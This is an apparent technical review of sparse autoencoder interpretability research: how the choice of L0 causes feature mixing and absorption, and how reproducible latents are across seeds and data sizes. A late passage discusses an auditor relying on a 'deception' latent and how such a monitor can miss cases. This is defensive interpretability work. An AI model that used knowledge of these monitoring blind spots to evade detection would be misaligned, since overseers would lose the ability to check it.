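The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. BatchTopK allows a fractional average L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained another SAE at 1.8, starting from the correct solution, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth feature, but none of each other's features. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of the fifth. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

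Negative correlations matter because most pairs of concepts in language have little to do with each other. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained at the true L0 again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features together. An SAE with more active latents than it needs can often reconstruct the same activation in several ways, and minimizing squared error does not select for the correct one.

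Starting with L0 too low caused errors that persisted after it was raised. In one run, L0 began at 20 and fell to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, and after another 5,000 steps at 11 the SAE had learned the correct features. In another, L0 began at 2 and rose to 11 on the same schedule, and many latents were still wrong at the end. It therefore seems safer to approach a target from above. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe in effect does this by raising λ gradually.

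### What this does to trade-off plots

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE with exactly the 50 correct directions and limited it to five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents at the same L0. If a researcher invented a training method that found the true features, the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0 would show it with a higher error than the mixed SAE at every L0 below 11, and the researcher would probably abandon it.

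This casts doubt on many published comparisons, such as the one between BatchTopK and JumpReLU by Bussmann and colleagues, which included L0 values of 32 and 64. If the true L0 is much higher, BatchTopK may have done better either because it learned better directions or because it mixed features more effectively, and we can't tell which from reconstruction error.

The plots still show what they were designed to show, how closely a few latents can approximate an activation. Someone who wants a compact approximation can reasonably accept mixed latents, but low error at a low L0 is no evidence that a latent stands for one concept.

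### Looking for the right value in the decoder

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions should overlap. Their score, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average over i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

If two latents should be at right angles but each contains 0.3 of a shared third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero.

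In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present per input. Some mixing remained because the SAE was too narrow. So even in this idealized setting, the correct L0 depends on the SAE's width as well as the data.

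The L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11, near the correct value, over a wide range of penalty strengths λ. This is probably because the toy features are either absent or clearly present. A JumpReLU latent stays on roughly when the square of its strength exceeds λ, so many values of λ separate the two cases equally well. Features in a language model may instead fade gradually towards zero, in which case L0 would keep changing with λ.

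For the language-model experiments, the team trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b over a range of L0 values, and scored each SAE on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply as L0 fell below that range. In both models, the "elbow" just before the sharp rise was near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked.

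On layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and around 250–300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high. However, the choice of L0 seems to matter only modestly, since with 16 latents per probe, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, run from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across L0 values of up to about 3,000.

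The agreement between the elbow and the probing peak is the best evidence that the argument applies to real models, but poor probing at low L0 could also have causes other than mixing. With only ten active latents per token, an SAE may fail to represent the concept being probed, even if none of those latents mixes features.

Another measure of interpretability leads to the opposite conclusion about which L0 is better. Balagansky and colleagues report better interpretability scores at an L0 of 32 than at 128 for separately trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. A latent may be easier to explain when it fires rarely, whether or not its direction is right.

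Chanin and colleagues had also found L0 less important in their earlier paper. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much more the old decoder directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. This "hedging degree" was far lower in wide SAEs than in narrow ones, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had a minor effect by comparison. The two papers are compatible because the hedging degree detects only the mixing that extra latents reduce. Together, they imply that setting L0 correctly won't give clean latents in an SAE that is too narrow. On some synthetic benchmarks, discussed later, recovery is poor even at the true L0.

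### How well the premises hold up

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restrict their study to features that are single directions, which excludes cases such as the circle of days of the week in GPT-2 small. An SAE could represent that circle with seven latents, one for each day, with one active at a time. It could also use four latents, one for each direction along two axes, with up to two active at a time. Both reconstruct every day perfectly, so it is unclear whether a day of the week should add one or two to the true L0.

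*Priors in Time* proves that if an SAE's limit on active latents is no higher than the number of dimensions in which activations vary around some point, the SAE can reconstruct them accurately only by using different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. Latents would therefore switch on and off where the network's representation changes smoothly.

*Priors in Time* also questions whether the number of features stays constant. In two language models, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant in a comparison signal built to have no such trend. The paper concludes that later tokens need more concepts to explain them. This evidence is indirect, because the dimension measures variation across many texts, not the number of concepts in one activation. If the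 conclusion is right, a true L0 still exists as an average, but it depends on the length of the training texts. That average may be too high for early tokens and too low for late ones.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU can vary the number of active latents between inputs because BatchTopK fixes only the average number and JumpReLU fixes only the thresholds. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates an input's complexity from its activation and uses the estimate to choose k between a minimum and a maximum. If the limits were 20 and 200, an input of medium complexity would get 110 active latents. The trainer still has to choose the limits. Approximate feature activation adds latents until their combined size is close to that of the activation, and can activate many more of them. In *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE of this type had an L0 of about 1,184, while the experimenters had set the others to about 380.

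One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results suggests that a single L0 may not suit every latent. They projected training activations onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs. A latent that mixes many features should overlap at least slightly with most inputs, which spreads the projections widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the distribution also had a large bump of very strong projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become mixtures, so that an L0 of 750 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs may perform better at a high L0 because each latent has its own threshold. If so, each latent needs the right threshold, and L0 is only a summary of those thresholds.

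The paper that introduced c_dec describes it as better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum, because some curves of c_dec against L0 have broad minima. In the paper's experiments, adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The score also doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so a dictionary of random directions would have a very low c_dec. If the network gives related concepts similar directions, a correct dictionary will have a higher score than a random one.

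Released SAEs mostly have an L0 below the proposed value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends 30–60. The elbow near 200 comes from a few layers of two small models, so it is too early to call the recommended range wrong for Gemma 3. Training SAEs over a range of L0 values on the same layers and comparing both c_dec and probing scores would be a fairly easy way to find out.

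### Description length as a rival criterion

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a way to choose L0 that doesn't assume a true value. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. If D is the width and each active latent's strength takes B bits, an activation needs at most about

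L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the sender has to specify which latents are active as well as how strong they are. A lower L0 saves bits directly, but keeping the error constant then usually requires a wider dictionary, which makes each latent more expensive to identify.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, about 25,000 latents and 7-bit strengths, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. A lookup table with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the other extreme, takes about 2,006. The paper reports 13,993 bits for the table because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by much less than the paper reports, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

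The "animal" and "bird" example shows how this criterion can disagree with sparsity. Without a cap on active latents, the correct pair of latents reconstructs every input. So does the pair in which one latent fires on birds and the other only on animals that are not birds. All the strengths are fixed, so the sender only has to say which latents are on:

| When the latents fire | L0 | Bits per input |
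|---|---|---|
| any animal; bird | 1.2 | 1.69 |
| animal that is not a bird; bird | 0.8 | 1.94 |

The second pair is sparser, but the first has a shorter description length. Sending the "bird" latent only when "animal" is on would reduce the first pair's description length to 1.52 bits.

Description length doesn't always favour the true features. Suppose two features are each present in half of all inputs and appear together in 45%. Encoding them with two latents takes 2 bits per input. Using three latents takes only 1.57 bits, with one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. Ayonrinde and colleagues see minimising description length as a reasonable rule for deciding when a combination should get its own latent. But following it would be a mistake for an auditor who wants to know what the network represents, because the network has no third feature.

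The team tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same reconstruction error. Latents in the very sparse, wide SAEs looked like whole digits, while those in the dense, narrow ones represented small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Strokes seem a sensible way to break up a digit, but nobody knows the true features of these images either.

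Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose L0 for an SAE of a given width, because it requires all the candidates to have nearly the same error. At a fixed width, changing L0 normally changes the error. Without that requirement, the formula would always select the lowest L0. The method also doesn't specify how much error to tolerate, and a different tolerance may lead to a different L0.

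### When a sparse sum is unique

The idea of a true L0 presupposes that an activation settles which features are present. Mathematicians have studied when that is so. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review a condition that depends on μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation is a sum of fewer than

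(1 + 1/μ)/2

directions, then it is the only way to build that activation from so few. For μ = 0.15, the bound is (1 + 6.67)/2 = 3.83, so the guarantee covers up to three active directions.

In the proof, subtracting two different sums that give the same activation leaves a combination of directions that cancels to zero. Directions that barely overlap can cancel only in groups of at least 1 + 1/μ. For μ = 0.15 that is 7.67, so the two sums must involve at least eight directions between them. If one sum uses three, the other must use at least five. Two different sums of four directions could give the same activation, so the guarantee stops at three.

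No SAE with an L0 near 200 could meet this condition in practice. A dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions, like those for Gemma-2-2b, has a μ of at least 0.02 under any arrangement of the directions. At that minimum, the guarantee would cover only 25 active latents. If the directions were random, the largest overlap among the roughly half a billion pairs would be around 0.13, and the guarantee would cover only four active latents.

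If an auditor finds that μ is 0.15 and L0 is 200, the simple guarantee doesn't apply, but the features may still be unambiguous. The bound depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most, and it assumes that overlaps add up as badly as possible. A sharper condition uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that can cancel one another. Any sum of fewer than half that many directions is unique. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the spark is 2,305, so sums of up to 1,152 directions are unique, including any with 200. But computing the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through combinations of directions, which is infeasible at this size.

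Even if the guarantee held, it would not show that an SAE had found the right latents. It applies to exact sums, and SAE reconstructions have errors, so other combinations may fit almost as well. Bruckstein and colleagues show that two standard search algorithms will find the right directions when the simple bound holds, but an SAE encoder computes its latents in a single pass and has no such guarantee. Most importantly, the theorem takes the dictionary as given. If the dictionary contains mixed latents, the description of each activation can be unique and still use the wrong terms.

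*On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives conditions under which the dictionary that produces the sparsest codes is unique and stable under noise. It also shows that some or all of the original directions may be recoverable when the spark condition fails, or when the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet such conditions. *HiPACE* (2026) describes whether a uniquely correct SAE dictionary exists as an open question, since SAEs trained independently on the same activations decompose them inconsistently.

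## How features change with dictionary size and random seed

To study how consistent SAE features are, researchers train SAEs on the same activations with different widths, or with the same width and different random initial weights (seeds), and compare the dictionaries. The result depends on the criterion for counting two features as the same.

### When two latents count as the same

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 17 in another. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

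cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each latent in the first SAE, researchers find the latent in the second with the most similar direction, and usually count the two as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, at which projecting one direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length, so matched latents are related but not necessarily the same.

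Several latents in one SAE can have the same nearest neighbour in the other. To avoid this, some researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, do this and also require the encoder rows to match, but found that the one-to-one rule itself hardly changes the count.

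### Feature splitting

Some latents in a smaller SAE split into several in a wider one. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider SAE, three latents took its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

Splitting is often harmless. An SAE with one latent for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L" is easy to understand, and some users may prefer it. But splitting can also leave the SAE without a latent for the general concept. If an SAE has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, a reader may not realise that the network treats them as one category. Each of the narrow latents then contains some of the punctuation direction.

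### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. They trained a linear classifier for each letter and looked for the latent closest to each classifier. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection for the Gemma 2 models, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S" and fired on most words beginning with S. It didn't fire on "short", which the classifier identified correctly.

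A latent for the word "short", number 1085, fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, which shows that it had been representing the S in place of the main latent.

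Sparsity rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, each with strength 1. The word "short" has both, so separate latents have a total strength, or L1, of 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single merged latent can produce it at a strength of 1.41. Ignoring shrinkage, the possibilities are:

| Latents | Word | "Starts with S" | "Short" | L1 | Active latents | Error |
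|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | sun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbed | sun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | short | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, so an L1 penalty favours the one whose "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". A cap on active latents also favours it, as it did with "animal" and "bird". The encoder can easily keep the latent inactive on "short". If the first coordinate is S and the second is "short", the encoder row (1, −1) gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

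Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which a specific feature never appears without a more general one. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one appeared only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still learned the other two correctly. If both features can also occur alone, an SAE needs a third latent to represent their combination, and this SAE had only one latent per feature. A wider SAE has extra latents and may use them for combinations.

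*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of Google's, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of S words and misses the rest for no obvious reason. The count in *A is for Absorption* is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents are completely silent and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The test also works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position in the text.

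Absorption makes it harder to choose a width, since wider SAEs have more absorption but less feature hedging. The implications for L0 are less clear. Higher L0 reduces absorption, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's case for raising it. But the first-letter latents with the best combined precision and recall came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, well below the 200 they suggest. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from this result, because it varies by letter.

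### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent absorption by changing the loss. They train nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls, so that the first m₁ latents form a small SAE, the first m₂ a larger one, and so on up to the full width. Each has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

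‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₙ‖²

Suppose the small dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent and only the full one contains the "short" latent. With separate latents, the small dictionary reconstructs the S in "short" and misses the rest, so its squared error is 1. With absorption, its S latent does not fire on "short" and the error is 2. The full dictionary has no error either way. Absorption still reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7.

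In artificial data with features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's latents for general features stopped firing when a more specific feature was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other SAEs, and their decoder directions overlapped less. They also explained slightly less variance and took somewhat longer to train.

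*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. All four SAEs below have about 65,000 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. "Loss recovered" is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Replacing the activations with zeros counts as 0%.

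| | Absorption | Loss recovered | Probing accuracy with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 12.0% | 98.9% | 66.9% |
| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 2.6% | 98.4% | 70.5% |
| BatchTopK, k = 160 | 12.9% | 99.1% | 64.6% |
| Matryoshka, k = 160 | 2.1% | 98.9% | 68.9% |

This looks like a good tradeoff for someone who wants to interpret individual latents, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that problems such as redundant latents remain. The smallest dictionary is also likely to hedge, because it is itself a narrow SAE.

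### No canonical set of units

Many researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

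One test of completeness inserted latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If reconstruction improved, the latent added new information. If it got worse, the narrower SAE already represented that information and the latent duplicated it. Latents whose best match had a similarity below 0.7 mostly improved reconstruction, while those above 0.7 mostly made it worse. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768.

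One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 elsewhere. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information altogether.

Some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents in a narrower SAE, so the wider SAEs did more than add missing features. These latents may be combinations that sparsity favours, like the earlier one for French recipes. For example, with three colours and three shapes, an SAE with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one active latent to represent a blue square, while an SAE with six separate colour and shape latents needs two.

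To test whether the first SAE's latents were atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke "Albert Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. For "Android operating system", the parts were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

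This is good evidence that the directions have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the network uses those parts. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and it is subject to the same sparsity pressures as any other SAE. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist. They advise choosing a width to suit the task.

### How many latents two seeds share

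SAEs of different widths could learn different features because they describe the same activations at different levels of detail. It is harder to explain why SAEs of the same width learn different features when only the random seed changes.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits this unmatched share as SAEs are added levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained.

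Unmatched latents had less accurate labels on average, but some had very clear labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired, but its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent with a clear label may therefore not appear in another run.

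SAEs shared fewer latents when they were wider or had more active latents, and shared more when they were trained for longer. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Google told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its original Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so overlap between them may be weak evidence of what independent runs would learn.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

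Identifying reliable latents requires comparing more than two SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). Each had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7.

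The average latent recurred in about 75% of the SAEs. This is the share that two seeds would have in common, so it is directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. It may be higher because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and used a different part of a different model. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The proportions depend heavily on the type of SAE:

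| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Raising k made TopK SAEs less reproducible. This is compatible with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most SAEs need a higher L0, because a latent can be reproducible and still wrong. For example, if a low k shifts an "animal" latent towards "bird", the shift depends on the data, so it should appear in every run.

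The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Setting groups of stable latents to zero hurt both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than zeroing four times as many unstable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

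Together, the unstable latents' directions spread over the equivalent of about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also described other SAEs' unstable latents well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same subspace of activation space.

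However, that region is so large that some overlap is inevitable. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a random direction. The better evidence is that each SAE's subspace fitted the other SAEs almost as well as it fitted the SAE it came from. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found weaker agreement. It compared the overall arrangement of latents in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with two seeds. The average similarity for the same layer was 0.376, where identical SAEs would score 1.

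Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to show how a shared subspace could cause instability. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. This happens because a point in a plane can be the sum of many different pairs of directions, so different SAEs learn different pairs.

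Different choices of axes for the same plane can't fully explain the low recurrence rate, even in the artificial data. If each SAE had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, the chance that a given latent had no match in another SAE would be only about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, because a similarity of 0.7 allows a difference of 45 degrees either way. Either few latents lay in the plane or most of them also mixed in directions from outside it. The subspaces did agree across seeds more than chance would predict, so the SAEs had found something in common.

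Increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that the remaining instability is not caused by too little training. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so stability seems to depend on what the language model has learned.

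The researchers also built an SAE from stable latents by pooling latents from several runs, removing duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. They then trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, although some of its latents became less reproducible during this training.

### What more data does

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

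| Share of latents also in the reference SAE | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

More data made the latents more reproducible, though most still failed the test at 50 million tokens. Reconstruction levelled off much sooner. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the average loss recovered was only 0.7 percentage points below the reference at 5 million tokens, and 0.2 points below at 25 million. An SAE can therefore recover almost as much loss as the reference while sharing hardly any of its latents. Absorption was worse with more data in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, where it was about 10 percentage points higher at 500 million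 tokens than at 5 million.

The strict threshold matters because a latent's counterpart can be a poor match. Among the ReLU SAEs, for example, a latent for medical terms was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, at a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma, compared with 2.2% under the strict threshold.

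Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if the data grow without limit, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The last condition is in doubt, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether real SAEs will converge.

The experiments have two weaknesses as tests of reproducibility. First, they may not compare independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists, both latents have the same number (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same initial weights, in which case SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. Second, the effects of more data are hard to separate from those of longer training. The paper says that every run had the same number of steps, but also that each selected activation was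 used once. These statements seem to conflict, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations would fill only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. It would also help to know what share of latents two SAEs have in common when both are trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. If they shared 35%, for example, the 29% found at 50 million tokens would be close to the most that could be expected.

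### Artefacts or different coordinates

An unstable latent has two main interpretations. It may be an artefact of one training run, with no counterpart in the language model, or it may be one of several valid coordinates for something real, just as a position on a map can be described using north and east or two diagonal roads.

In a November 2026 paper, Delisle and Tan provide the clearest example of an artefact. A few enormous activation values create the dominant direction already described in Qwen-2.5-7B, and similar ones in other models. Suppose an activation has a strength of 10 along such a direction, written (10, 0). One latent can reproduce this exactly, but so can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33, because their second components cancel. The L1 of the pair is 16.7 instead of 10, but TopK doesn't penalize strength, so when it has spare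 places, training doesn't favour the single latent, and different seeds produce different sets of latents.

These latents look very important because removing the first of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), which introduces a large error in an unrelated direction and disrupts the language model. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of top latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction quality.

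This can be consistent with the finding that unstable latents have little effect, because the latents that split the dominant direction among themselves make up only about 1% of the dictionary. They fill the top of an importance ranking, but a random sample of unstable latents would probably contain few of them.

When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models, but SAEs trained with different seeds still shared only 44–68% of their latents across the whole dictionary. The artefact explains why the most influential latents are unreliable, but not why so many others are. The shared subspaces suggest that some of the others are alternative coordinates. Others may be real features that only some runs learned, since an SAE with limited width has to leave some features out. The Supreme Court latent could be one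 of these.

Suppose an auditor relies on one latent labelled "deception". If the latent is an artefact, its label describes a quirk of the SAE, and the auditor should discard it. If the latent is one of several valid coordinates, the model does represent something in that region, but the latent's boundaries are arbitrary. Its failure to activate would then be weak evidence that deception is absent, because in another run a different latent might have covered the same case. The auditor should instead monitor the whole group of related latents, or train a classifier on the subspace they span. If the latent is a real feature that other runs left out, the auditor can use it but can't confirm it by looking for it in the SAEs from those runs.

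Training a second SAE with a different seed is a first check on whether a latent is stable, and it takes little compute. In the GPT-2 experiment, where latents recurred 75% of the time on average and about 10% were unstable, a latent that finds a match in one new run has less than a 1% chance of being unstable, compared with at least 37% for a latent that doesn't. A match doesn't rule out absorption, though, because the same pressure towards sparsity acts in every run, and a "deception" latent could fail to fire on the same kinds of deception each time.

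## Monosemanticity and the scores proposed for it

Latents that recur across training runs also tend to have clearer meanings. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, network and SAE. A monosemantic unit responds to a single concept. But a unit can recur in every run and still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a polysemantic neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

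Researchers apply that definition in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at ICML 2026, lists five tests in current use. A unit may count as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role in the network, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

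### An exact definition

An exact definition of monosemanticity needs a set of concepts, a body of text or images to test on, and a threshold for firing. A latent is monosemantic if the same concept from the set is present every time the latent exceeds the threshold, which means that concept has 100% precision as a label for the latent. Recall doesn't matter, so a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on the word "short" can still be monosemantic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds that the concepts must be at a stated level of detail. Otherwise the set could include "text", and every latent in a language model would count as monosemantic.

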